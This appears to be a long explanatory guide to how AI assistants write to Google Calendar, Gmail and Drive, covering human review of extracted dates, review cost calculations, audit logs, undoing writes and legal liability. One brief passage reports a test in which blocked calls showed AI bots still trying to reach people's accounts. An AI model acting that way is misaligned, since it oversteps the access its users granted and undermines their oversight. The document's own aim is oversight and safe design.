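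Switching off approval prompts can lead to problems. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents working with files. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information, with some reports involving both.

### How well people check extracted data

Checking 40 dates against a letter is a different task from deciding whether to allow a command. The closest large study to the date-checking task is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so they knew what people should have caught.

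| Error in the AI's figure | Similar error in the school letter | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up digits | 11 June becomes 17 June | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong row or column | Sports day gets the date of the line below | About 77% |
| A figure that breaks the task's rules | A break ends a day early because of how Google counts end dates | 31% |

People are fairly good at noticing that two things don't match, but much worse at spotting errors when they have to understand a rule to do so. An approval prompt should therefore show the result in ordinary words. A parent can compare "Monday 15 to Friday 19 February" with the letter, but would need to know Google's convention for end dates to tell whether 20 February is correct.

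A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. People rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to type in the right one, so a parent should be able to mark an entry as wrong without fixing it immediately. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. This is a problem for integrators because people who connect an assistant to their calendar are probably less sceptical than most.

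Beck and colleagues' participants spent 55 seconds on an average table, mostly because they had to find the right cell. Checking is much faster when the software shows where each value came from. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026), users saw the extracted points drawn over the original chart and verified 15 points in about 32 seconds, or roughly 2 seconds each.

### Better evidence and misleading highlights

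More information in a prompt helps people refuse bad actions, but it slows them down. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe case, the agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, but earlier it had filled that file with data the user said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four prompts:

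| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the first and last prompts is large, but the gap between the last two is less certain because only 20 people saw each prompt. The adjusted estimate for that gap ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Volunteers also refused more harmless actions as the prompts grew more detailed. Because half the requests were unsafe, volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious, unlike a parent who has seen 100 correct entries in a row.

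Highlighting the facts a model used can make reviewers miss more of its mistakes. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a language model's answers were correct, and some of them saw answers with these facts highlighted. Those students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62 and recognised slightly more of the correct answers. But they caught only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72% without highlights, because the highlights made even wrong answers look well supported.

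For the school letter, this is a reason to mark only the doubtful entries, as the batch prompt described earlier does. A green tick beside each matched line could encourage the parent to skim. False reassurance was also a main worry about adoption in the workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool for reviewing data from medical reports. The tool directs people to the fields that need interpretation and divides the work into batches.

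Reviewing only some of the entries could save a lot of time. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), an average of 76% of an AI's checks on application fields needed no human intervention. But evaluators determined this afterwards, while a calendar assistant has to predict which entries are doubtful before anybody has looked at them.

### What reviewing the letter costs and saves

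Designers compared the drawbacks of asking users and acting automatically long before language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read an email, guessed the date of any meeting in it and filled in a calendar appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and used it to decide whether to do nothing, ask or go ahead. Suppose the right choice between acting and not acting is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 either way because it interrupts the user. The program should then do nothing below a probability of 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%.

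With the school letter, the parent has already said that they want the entries, so the uncertainty is about whether each one is correct. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

- The assistant gets 2% of entries wrong, independently of each other.
- The parent takes 5 seconds to check an entry and catches 70% of errors.
- The backend flags 8 doubtful entries, which contain 80% of the errors.
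- Typing an entry by hand takes 30 seconds, and the parent also gets 2% wrong.

On average, 40 entries contain 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 errors. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If the parent checks everything, that takes 200 seconds and leaves 0.24 errors. It's worthwhile if the errors caught would have cost more time than the checking did:

```
error rate × share caught × cost of a missed error > checking time
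0.02 × 0.7 × cost > 5 seconds
cost > 357 seconds, or about 6 minutes
```

This leaves out the time needed to correct an error after finding it. If a correction takes 30 seconds, the break-even point rises to 387 seconds.

Checking only the 8 flagged entries takes 40 seconds and leaves about 0.35 errors. The total cost of each option, including the expected cost of the remaining errors, depends on how much a missed error costs:

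| Option | User's time | Errors left | Total if a missed error costs 1 minute | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 s | 0.80 | 48 s | 480 s | 1,440 s |
| Check 8 flagged entries | 40 s | 0.35 | 61 s | 251 s | 674 s |
| Check all 40 | 200 s | 0.24 | 214 s | 344 s | 632 s |
| Type all 40 by hand | 1,200 s | 0.80 | 1,248 s | 1,680 s | 2,640 s |

Under these assumptions, skipping review takes the least total time if a missed error wastes less than about 90 seconds. Checking only the flagged entries is fastest overall if it wastes between about 90 seconds and 24 minutes, and checking everything is fastest above that. Typing by hand takes 20 minutes and is never the best option.

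A wrong room number may take a minute to sort out, while a missed parents' evening could take half an hour of emails to rearrange. For a letter like this, checking at least the flagged entries makes sense. The case for checking the others is less clear, because doing so takes another 160 seconds and catches only 0.11 more errors.

### Changing the assumptions

The break-even point for checking all 40 entries moves a great deal when one assumption changes:

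| Changed assumption | Time to check everything | Errors left | Worthwhile if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 s | 0.24 | 6 minutes |
| The assistant gets 0.5% of entries wrong | 200 s | 0.06 | 24 minutes |
| The assistant gets 5% wrong | 200 s | 0.60 | 2 minutes |
| Checking takes 2 seconds an entry | 80 s | 0.24 | 2 minutes |
| Checking takes 15 seconds an entry | 600 s | 0.24 | 18 minutes |
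| The parent catches 31% of errors | 200 s | 0.55 | 13 minutes |
| The parent catches 13.6% of errors | 200 s | 0.69 | 31 minutes |

The two lowest catch rates are for the rule errors in Beck and colleagues' study and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Checking an entry in 5 seconds while catching 70% of errors seems realistic only if the prompt shows each date next to the matching line of the letter. If the parent has to search the letter for each line, checking will take longer and catch fewer errors.

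The value of flagging depends on how well the flags predict errors. If the backend flagged 8 entries at random, they would contain only 20% of the errors on average, and checking them would leave 0.69 errors instead of 0.35. An integrator should measure the flags' accuracy on letters whose correct entries are known before telling parents they can skip the other 32 entries.

Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing or removing correct entries. The letter has about 39 correct entries. If the parent wrongly removes 1% of them, that adds 0.39 errors and raises the break-even point from 6 minutes to about 20. At 1.4%, review creates as many errors as it catches. In Yan's study, people who reviewed every action blocked about 6% of the actions their task required. Some may have preferred to do those things themselves, but wrong rejections still seem common enough to matter.

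### When the average misleads

The calculation treats errors as independent, but a single cause can make many entries wrong. Suppose the model assumes the wrong school year in one letter out of 50, so that one family gets 40 wrong dates, and the other 49 letters have no errors. The average is still 0.8 errors per letter, but the chance that a letter contains any error falls from 55% to 2%.

A quick look is then much more effective. If the parent has a 70% chance of noticing the problem in any one entry, checking three entries takes 15 seconds and catches it 97% of the time. That assumes the three checks are independent. But if the parent has also forgotten which year the letter is for, they'll miss the error in all 40 entries.

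Li and colleagues found this kind of clustering. Their best model averaged 86% but fell below 65% on a few reports, some of which had unusual formatting. They warn that a reviewer who expects an occasional error may overlook a report in which a third of the fields are wrong. To help reviewers, the backend can flag the whole letter when its layout is unfamiliar.

An early check can also keep the assistant from repeating a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for choosing when an agent should stop for confirmation, with the aim of minimising the user's total time on the task. Checking too often wastes time, but an early error can spoil all the later steps if the user checks only at the end. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants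 preferred them. For a long school handbook, the assistant could show the user the first five dates before processing the rest.

Rare, severe errors cause a different problem. Suppose 199 out of 200 missed errors take up two minutes each, but one takes up 20 hours because a child waits alone outside a closed school and the family spends days dealing with the consequences. The average is about 8 minutes, which is above the break-even point, although almost every error is far below it. The parent should spend more time checking pick-up times and closures and less on the cake sale, rather than checking everything equally.

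The family probably won't see this risk in its own record, because 30 letters would contain about 24 errors, with an 89% chance that none is the severe kind. It's also doubtful that 20 hours of anybody's time fairly measures the harm of frightening a child. For harms like this, an integrator should require review because of what could happen, even without an average that justifies it.

The calculation also counts only the user's time. Suppose a parent has the assistant email the date of a class trip to 30 families, and the date is wrong. The parent spends five minutes on an apology, which is less than the 6-minute break-even point, so by that measure review wasn't worthwhile. But if each family loses ten minutes, the families lose five hours in total. They didn't choose the assistant or agree to the risk, so the sender's willingness to skip review shouldn't be enough to justify skipping it.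 A co-parent who shares the family calendar is in a similar position whenever the assistant writes to it.

### A rule for widening or withdrawing automatic writing

An assistant that has handled many letters well should need less checking, but its approval record is a poor measure of how well it has done. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work in software described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit, tiredness or time pressure. Repeated approval therefore doesn't show that a user wants the system to make the same decision alone. Corrections are better evidence, because someone has to notice an error to correct it.

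By the earlier calculation, checking an entry is worthwhile if the correction rate multiplied by the time lost to a missed error is greater than the time the check takes. If a missed error loses 10 minutes and a check takes 5 seconds, checking is worthwhile when the parent corrects more than one entry in 120 (5/600). The integrator doesn't need to know what share of errors the parent catches, because the correction rate already reflects it.

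This test should apply separately to flagged and unflagged entries. Under the earlier assumptions, the parent would correct about one flagged entry in 18 and one unflagged entry in 286. The assistant could therefore write the unflagged entries automatically while the parent keeps checking the flagged ones.

As with a trial for unwanted writes, a short run of good results isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from published tests and updating it after each success or failure. Their model would use the average of the updated estimate. For removing a safeguard, it's safer to use the upper end of the plausible range. To be 95% confident that the true correction rate is below one in 120, an integrator needs roughly this many entries:

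| Corrections so far | Unflagged entries checked | Letters, with 32 unflagged entries each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 12 |
| 1 | 570 | 18 |
| 2 | 760 | 24 |

These figures are minimums because errors within one letter tend to have the same cause. A family that gets three letters a year would need four years to reach the minimum in the first row. Checking every entry in those letters takes ten minutes a year, so the family has little reason to stop checking. Automation is more useful to somebody who receives several such messages a week. An integrator with many customers can collect evidence much faster by combining results from different schools.

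The full rule has five parts:

1. **Start with review, and keep separate records.** Good results with new events from the school's letters say nothing about updates, deletions or emails.
2. **Count only real checks.** If the parent approves 40 entries in three seconds, the record shouldn't gain 40 checked entries. It should include errors that either parent fixes later.
3. **Test the reviewer too.** A low correction rate can mean that the assistant is accurate or that the parent has stopped looking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs, and recommends measuring how well it works. An organisation can plant a wrong entry in a prompt, as Anthropic did, provided the backend can never write it. A family can compare one letter in full with the calendar.
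4. **Widen one step at a time, with the user's agreement.** The backend can offer to add unflagged entries automatically once the record passes the test. Yan similarly suggests turning repeated decisions into a narrow rule that the user confirms. Actions that already need approval every time should keep it however good the record is, and so should any that could cause severe harm.
5. **Withdraw faster than you widen.** One severe error, or two errors with the same cause, should bring back full review. So should a new model, a change to the connector or an unfamiliar letter format.

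After widening automatic writes, the parent should still check a randomly chosen letter in full from time to time. Otherwise, the parent will make fewer corrections because nobody is looking, and the assistant's record will seem to improve. If the school replaces its typed list with a photographed poster in September, the parent should go back to reviewing every entry until the assistant has built up a record with the new format.

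## Recording, attributing and undoing what the assistant did

Suppose the other parent opens the family calendar in February and finds a museum trip on 4 March. The event names the uploading parent as its creator, but that parent doesn't remember adding it. To find out what happened, they need answers to six questions:

| Question | Answer for the museum trip | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Someone added an all-day event | Google's records and the integrator's |
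| Which assistant did it? | The one the parent connected in December | The integrator's log, and Google's if the account belongs to an organisation |
| On whose authority? | The uploading parent's | Both |
| From what source? | Line 17 of the school letter | The integrator's log |
| Who approved it? | The uploading parent, in a batch of 37 | The integrator's log |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, by deleting the event | The integrator's log, checked against the current event |

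Organisations can search Google's logs in the Admin console. A family with free accounts has no Admin console, so the integrator's log is the only detailed record it can get.

### One record for each write

The integrator should keep a separate record for each write, since any of the 37 calls can fail or need reversing on its own. The record for the museum trip could look like this:

```
record          import-0104-17
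time            4 January 2027, 19:42:10 UTC
action          create_event
calendar        <ID of the family calendar>
event           <ID that Google returned>
before          no event
after           Year 4 museum trip, 4 March 2027, all day,
                "back by 4" in the description, no guests
account         parent@example.com
authority       OAuth grant of 2 December 2026, calendar.events
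request         "Add everything to the family calendar"
assistant       <OAuth client ID>, <connector and model versions>
source          <fingerprint of the letter>, line 17
approval        parent@example.com, 19:41:52, batch of 37,
                <fingerprint of the approved list>
outcome         created, read back, matches the plan
undo            delete this event if nobody has changed it since
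```

The `before` field is empty here, but for a moved event it would hold the old time, which the backend needs to undo the change.

The fingerprint of the list lets an investigator check that the event matches what was on the parent's screen, which a plain "approved: yes" would not. If the assistant acted under a standing approval, the record should identify that setting and the date the parent chose it, because the parent never saw this event.

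The backend should save the record as "planned" before it sends the call and add the outcome afterwards. If it crashes in between, it can use the unfinished record to find out which event to look for on the calendar. The log should also include calls that the backend blocked. In NewCore's test of Grok Bot, blocked calls were the only sign that the bots were still trying to reach people's accounts. The model's own explanation of what it did is weaker evidence than the log.

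Parents need a readable version of this log. Google's *Log activity and errors*, a guide for developers who build steps for Workspace Studio, recommends that each entry link to the item the step created or changed and that errors explain what failed. By default, Studio's activity tab gives only the name of the step, so a parent looking for the museum trip could find forty entries that all read "Create event".

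### Joining two incomplete logs

Google can record that an application created an event, but it has no copy of the letter and no record of which line the event came from. The integrator has the letter and the approval, but it can't see later changes to the event, such as the other parent moving it, or requests that a thief sends directly to Google with a stolen token.

The event ID links the assistant's own record of a calendar event to the entry in Google's Calendar log. Google returns the ID when the assistant creates the event, and the ID is also a field in the log. For email, the equivalent is the message ID in the header, and for Drive it's the document ID. Matching by time is less reliable because an assistant can make 37 similar writes in a minute.

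Once an administrator has matched the logs, the gaps are informative:

| Where the write appears | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | An ordinary write | Nothing, unless the write itself was wrong |
| The integrator's log only | The call failed, or Google's log is late | Check the calendar itself |
| Google's log only, under the integrator's client ID | A bug skipped the integrator's logging, or somebody stole a token | Treat it as a security incident until someone explains it |

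They shouldn't be compared too soon, because calendar entries usually take tens of minutes to appear and can take a couple of hours, while OAuth entries can take a few hours, according to Google's *Data retention and lag times*. In rare cases, Google may not report an event at all.

Google keeps most of these logs for six months, and administrators can't change that. Suppose that in early September a school's assistant adds sports day to the calendar with the wrong date, and nobody notices until June. Google's record of who added it will have expired in March. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* explains that an organisation that needs a longer history can forward its logs to Google Cloud and set its own retention period there, but it has to turn on forwarding before it needs the old entries.

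### What Google's logs show about outside assistants

When an employee's assistant adds a calendar event, the log lists the employee as the actor. Google's *Calendar log events* describes a separate column with the application's name, its OAuth client ID and whether it was impersonating a user. Administrators have to add this column to their search results, and without it they could easily conclude that the employee made the change by hand.

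Google also has fields for an agent's ID, name and product. So far it fills them in only for Workspace Studio flows, though it says it will support additional agents later. Another field, "By an agent", is either true or false. Google doesn't specify whether the field is true for an outside assistant's actions, even if the assistant's integrator has marked its client as an AI agent. An administrator can find out by having the assistant add a test event and checking the resulting entry.

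The "User approved" field is either true or blank. A blank could mean that nobody approved the action, or that the user approved it in the assistant's own application and Google has no record of the approval. Telling the two apart requires the integrator's log.

The documented fields differ between logs:

| Log | Identifies an outside app | Identifies a Studio flow | Has "User approved" | Usual delay |
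|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tens of minutes |
| Gmail | Yes | Yes, except in message delivery events | Not listed | A couple of minutes |
| Drive | Yes | Not listed, but announced in August | Not listed | A couple of minutes |
| OAuth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to a few hours |

The Gmail and Drive rows draw on Google's *Gmail log events* and *Drive log events*. Google warns that its list of Drive fields is incomplete.

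The OAuth log records when a user granted or revoked an application's access, and for which scopes. According to Google's *OAuth log events*, some Enterprise, Education and Cloud Identity editions also record individual API calls, with the method and the size of the response. The size can suggest whether an assistant fetched one email or thousands, but not what the emails contained.

Google's reporting interface has let administrators filter log data by OAuth client ID since March 2026, according to Google's *Workspace audit logs* (2026). This is the quickest way to list what one assistant did across an organisation. The list may be incomplete if the integrator has changed its client ID, as some did in November when Google began requiring agent clients for its MCP servers. In that case, administrators should also search for the old ID.

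Finding out what an assistant read takes more care, because when an application opens a Drive file through Google's API, Google records "Item content accessed" instead of a view or download. A search for views and downloads would miss it. Google's *Gmail Activity Events* lists a comparable event for an application that accesses a message on a user's behalf. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced that when Gemini, Google's own assistant, reads a message for a user, the log names Gemini as the application.

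In May 2026, Google added an AI control center to the Admin console. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) presents it as one place to see AI usage and security settings. The center's four parts cover AI access, security for individual AI products, general data protection, and privacy and compliance. It's available to the Enterprise Standard and Plus editions, and Google marked some settings "Coming soon" at launch. Its first usage figures covered Gemini and Google's own applications. An administrator still needs the Calendar log to investigate a calendar entry made by an outside assistant.

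### What Google offers for its own flows

Google can identify its own Studio flows much more precisely. The controls it announced in August 2026 give each new flow a unique identifier, which appears in the logs of the services the flow changes. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* also lists an ID for each run and events for the start and end of each step. If a flow added the museum trip, an administrator could trace the addition to one step of one run, although the Calendar log would still show the flow's owner as the actor.

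Administrators can also choose whether colleagues see that a flow took an action. By default, the action appears under the flow's name with the owner's details attached, but if attribution is turned off, only the owner's name appears. This setting changes only the display. Quinney explains that the audit log records both the flow and the user whose authority it used. A visible label would have helped Shane Mac's colleague, who thought Mac had written the agent's Slack post.

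Administrators can use the Agent access management dashboard to pause flows and withdraw individual scopes. Pausing a flow stops current and future runs. Withdrawing a scope leaves the flow running, though it might not work as expected.

Most of these controls have narrow coverage:

| Control | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Application name and client ID in logs | Outside applications in organisations | Household accounts |
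| Flow identifier in logs | Newly created Studio flows | Older flows and outside assistants |
| Choice of attribution (beta) | Newly created Studio flows | The same |
| Pausing a flow or withdrawing one scope | Newly created Studio flows | Older flows, and possibly many new ones |

The last row is uncertain because Google's pages conflict. Google announced in August that newly created flows would appear in the dashboard after the rollout, but its help page on flows' data access limits this to new flows created by testers on an approved list. An administrator should check that a flow appears there before relying on the dashboard in an emergency.

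### Acting as the user or under its own account

An assistant with its own Google account is much easier to spot in a log. Anthropic uses this approach in Claude Tag, a beta product that lets teams use Claude in shared chat channels. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* tells administrators to create a dedicated Google account for the connector, partly because its activity then appears under a separate identity in Google's audit log. Anthropic presents the connector as a way to read documents, events and email, but a dedicated account would also help attribute writes.

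| | Assistant acts as the user | Assistant has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Actor in Google's log | The user | The assistant's account |
| Creator shown on an event | The user | The assistant's account |
| What's hard to establish | Whether the user or the assistant did it | Which person asked for it |
| What the integrator has to record | The assistant's part in each write | The person behind each request |

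If anyone in a channel can give Claude a task, Claude's account name shows that Claude acted but not who asked it to, so the integrator has to save the requester's name as well. For a family, the dedicated account described earlier lets the other parent see from the event itself that the assistant added it.

A service account doesn't always provide this separation. With domain-wide delegation, Google logs the impersonated user as the actor, according to the workplace search company Glean. The backup company Afi gives customers the client IDs they need to distinguish its activity from their employees' in the log. Without those IDs, a backup could look like an employee downloading hundreds of files.

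Another option is to keep the user's identity and add a second log for agents. WordPress VIP, which hosts websites for large organisations, records each agent's calls in a separate log under the name of the person who authorised them. The separate log is a good idea, but the company goes too far in *Secure MCP Is the Access Model Enterprise AI Agents Have Been Missing* when it argues that security teams have nothing new to approve if an agent runs as an authenticated user. An agent with the same permissions as an employee can behave quite differently.

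### How much to keep

A complete log is also a second copy of private information. Google's logs contain Gmail subject lines and email addresses, Drive search queries, and Calendar event titles. If an employee deletes an appointment called "Dr Shah, 3pm", the title can stay in the log for up to six months, and administrators can't remove it.

Integrators have more choice about what they store. They need old values to reverse changes and source passages to explain them, but not forever. One workable division is:

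| Information | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IDs, times, actions and approvals | 12 months | Covers a school year |
| Old and new values, and the source line | Until 30 days after the event | Allows corrections while they still matter |
| The whole letter | Until the import ends | The parent has the original |
| Access and refresh tokens | Never in the log | Anyone who could read the log could use them |

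These periods are suggestions, and an integrator may be legally required to keep some records longer. If the parent loses the original letter after the stored copy is deleted, nobody can check whether the assistant missed an entry, because the fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recreate the text.

Fingerprints of short texts need extra protection because someone who obtained the log could calculate the fingerprints of thousands of likely appointments and see which match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the integrator stores the key separately from the log. The log may also contain information about people who never connected an assistant. If the other parent wrote a note in an event and the assistant then changed it, the old note is in the `before` field. The integrator should encrypt that field and restrict who can read it.

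### What anyone can undo

Before reversing a write, the backend should fetch the item and compare it with the `after` field. If they match, code can reverse the change. If the other parent has added "bring wellies" to the museum trip, deleting the event would erase that note, so the backend should ask the user first.

| What the assistant did | How to reverse it | Time limit | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
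| Created an event | Delete it by its ID | None | Plans people have already made around it |
| Changed an event | Restore the saved values | As long as the integrator keeps them | Guests' emails about the change |
| Deleted an event | Restore it from the calendar's trash | About 30 days | Cancellation emails |
| Notified guests | Send a correction | None | The original emails |
| Sent an email | Use "Undo send" in Gmail, or send a correction | Up to 30 seconds for "Undo send" | Every copy already delivered |
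| Moved mail to the trash | Move it back | 30 days | Nothing, if someone restores it in time |
| Permanently deleted mail | Ask a Workspace administrator to restore it | 25 days | A household has no administrator to ask |
| Edited a Google Doc or Sheet | Restore an earlier version | No fixed limit, but Google may merge old versions | Copies of the wrong version |
| Replaced another type of file, such as a PDF | Restore the previous version | 30 days or 100 versions | The same |
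| Moved a file to the trash | Restore it | 30 days | Nothing, if someone restores it in time |
| Shared a file | Remove the new access | None | Copies and downloads |
| Added rows to a Sheet | Find the rows by their contents and delete them | None | Decisions based on the wrong rows |
| Changed or deleted rows in a Sheet | Restore the saved values | As long as the integrator keeps them | Nothing, if nobody used the wrong values |

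These are Google's usual periods. An organisation's retention rules can change them, and anyone with the right access can empty a trash folder early.

Calendar changes are harder to undo than changes in Docs because Calendar has no comparable version history. Google's administrator log includes a field for an event's old title but lists no field for its old start time. If the integrator didn't save that time before moving sports day, the parents may have to find the letter again to look it up.

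Undoing an invitation can create more email. Google's *Calendar API . events* shows that the API's setting for guest emails also applies to deletions. If the assistant invited a guest to 40 events and then deleted them with notifications on, the guest could also receive 40 cancellation emails. It's usually kinder to turn notifications off and send one explanation. But guests who use another calendar service may need the cancellation emails for the events to disappear, so the integrator should check for such guests first.

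A sent email is slightly easier to contain if it stayed within the organisation. Administrators with Google's security investigation tool can delete specific messages from users' mailboxes, though some people may already have read them. They can't delete mail that went to another organisation or a private address. Drafts are easy to undo because a person can delete them before anyone else sees them. But the assistant may not be able to correct its own draft because, as Smith points out, Google's public Gmail server can't change a draft after creating it.

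Restoring an earlier version of a file also removes everything people wrote afterwards. If the assistant overwrote one cell of the lunch money spreadsheet on Monday and the other parent added ten payments on Tuesday, restoring Monday's version would lose all ten. Writing the old value back into that cell is better. The backend should find added rows by their contents because row numbers shift when somebody inserts a row above them.

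Removing access to a file shared by mistake prevents further viewing, but it doesn't retrieve copies. An organisation's Drive log can show whether someone made one. If an outsider copies the file, Google records a "Source Copy" event on the original with the type "External". The organisation won't see what happens to the copy after that.

### Why disconnecting the assistant repairs nothing

If a parent disconnects the assistant, the wrong entries it made stay in the calendar, because they are now ordinary calendar data and don't depend on the assistant's token. A spreadsheet that the assistant shared with a stranger also stays shared.

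Disconnecting can make the repair harder, because the integrator's code can no longer delete the entries and some integrators may also delete their records when a user leaves. The parent should save the list of event IDs before closing an account with the integrator.

### What to do after a bad import

Suppose the assistant put the 37 events on "Year 4 Families", the calendar that 30 households share, instead of the family's own calendar. The parent notices an hour later.

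1. **Stop the agent.** The parent presses the stop button and turns off any scheduled imports. In an organisation, an administrator can pause a Studio flow from the dashboard if it appears there. For other flows, Google's *Stop a Workspace Studio flow as an admin* explains how to find the flow's ID in the log and ask Google's support team to stop it. If that would take too long, the administrator can move the owner to a separate organisational unit and turn Studio off there, which stops all of that person's flows. For Google's Workspace work agents, blocking data access isn't enough to stop the agent. Google notes that a blocked agent can still do tasks that don't need Google data.

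2. **Revoke access.** If somebody may have stolen a token, the parent should do this immediately in the Google Account settings, and an administrator can do it in the Admin console. A security rule reproduced by detection.fyi in *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* also recommends resetting the user's credentials if the account seems compromised, ending active sessions and reviewing every other application with access. For a plain mistake like this one, the integrator can block the model from all its tools but keep the token until its code has cleaned up. The parent can then revoke it.

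3. **List the writes.** The integrator's log should contain 37 event IDs on the wrong calendar. The backend should also fetch that calendar's events for the same period, in case the log missed one. An administrator would compare the list with Google's log, filtered by client ID, and use the Calendar log's notification entries to find out who got an email. The list should include anything else the assistant did during the run, even if nobody has complained about it.

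4. **Reverse them in order.** Changes that expose private information come first, so the backend should begin with the parents' evening slots and payment deadlines that 30 households can see. Next come deletions that are about to pass their time limit, and events happening today or tomorrow. When the assistant changed one item several times, the backend has to work backwards from the latest change. If it moved sports day from 9:30 to 10:00 and then to 11:00, undoing the changes in reverse gives 10:00 and then 9:30. Undoing them in the original order would leave the event at 10:00. The backend should log each reversal as a new write and read the calendar again at the end.

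5. **Tell the people affected.** Anyone who might act on a wrong entry soon should hear before the cleanup is finished. The message should explain what happened, what the family has fixed and what the reader needs to do. For example: "Our calendar assistant added 37 of our family's entries to the Year 4 calendar at 19:42 by mistake. We removed 36 by 20:50. Someone has edited the museum trip on 4 March, so we've left it there. If that was you, please tell us whether you want to keep it."

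## Who is responsible for a write, and under which rules

If an assistant's wrong write costs somebody money or exposes private information, courts and regulators mostly apply older rules on contracts, negligence, defective products and data protection, because few laws mention AI assistants. These rules differ between countries. Responsibility also depends on how many companies were involved. Anthropic is both the integrator and the model developer for Claude's own connector, whereas a small company's assistant may run on a model that somebody else trained.

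This is roughly where things stand in three common cases. "Open" means that lawyers can still argue either way.

| Who | A wrong event makes a parent miss an appointment | An email orders something nobody wanted | A file goes to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owes any missed-appointment fee | Probably has to pay the seller | Few data protection duties at home |
| Employer | Answers to the client if it was a work meeting | Has to pay if the employee had authority to order, or seemed to | Has to deal with the breach, and may owe compensation |
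| Integrator | Open: depends on its contract, consumer law and how careful it was | Open: may owe the user something, but rarely the seller | Has to keep data secure. Open: whether it answers for the choice of recipient |
| Model developer, if separate | Open, and hard to prove | Open, and hard to prove | Has security duties if it processes the file |
| Google | Probably nothing, if it carried out a valid request | The same | Has its own security duties, but didn't choose the recipient |

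### A missed appointment

Suppose the assistant enters an orthodontist's appointment in a parent's calendar for the day after the correct date, and the clinic charges £50 for the missed visit. The parent owes the £50, because the parent made the booking and the clinic had nothing to do with the assistant.

It is less clear whether the parent can recover the money from the integrator. In Britain, a business that sells a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't remove that duty. Leaving out a simple weekday check might prove carelessness, though one wrong date alone doesn't. The law firm Ashurst reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published a paper on AI agents and consumers on 9 March 2026, with guidance for businesses that use agents. Few parents would sue over £50, so the integrator's refund policy probably matters more than whether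 it is legally liable.

The EU dropped its planned directive on AI liability in 2025. In France, that leaves the general law on fault and contracts and new EU rules on defective products, according to *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from CIANum, the French advisory council on AI and digital technology. The product rules cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate for injuries, damaged property and the destruction of private data, but not for a clinic's fee, so a family whose calendar an assistant had wiped beyond recovery would have a better claim than one seeking to recover such a fee.

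California no longer lets companies avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*), but the injured person still has to show why the company should pay.

### An order sent by email

Suppose a parent in the US asks the assistant what class photos cost, and the assistant emails the photographer an order for ten prints. The main law that applies is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has its own statute on electronic records. UETA applies only to business, commercial and governmental dealings between two or more people, so it covers the photo order but not changes to the family calendar.

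Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. One of its examples is a computer programmed to order goods when inventory data meets set conditions. An assistant working under a standing approval is in much the same position.

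*Automated transactions; contracts*, the Massachusetts General Court's version of Section 14, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The photographer therefore doesn't have to prove that the parent read the order, though ordinary contract law still determines whether the emails amount to an agreement and on what terms.

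Lawyers disagree more about whether the parent can cancel. Section 10 lets individuals undo the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets this more broadly, as letting people cancel purchases that an agent made for them if it gave them no chance to prevent or correct a mistake.

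The official comment limits this right to human errors, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, and leaves a machine's errors mainly to the ordinary law of mistake. This narrower reading fits the section's wording better, so a parent shouldn't count on cancelling this way. A lawyer could argue that the assistant is the integrator's agent and that the parent made the mistake in dealing with it, but this would stretch a rule meant for buyers and sellers. The ordinary law of mistake helps most when the seller had reason to notice the error. Ten prints for one child might look odd to the photographer, but one print in the wrong size wouldn't.

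A parent who clicked "Send" on an approval prompt that clearly showed an order for ten prints has little basis for disputing it. The prompt therefore protects the seller and the integrator as well as the user, which is another reason for it to show the exact order.

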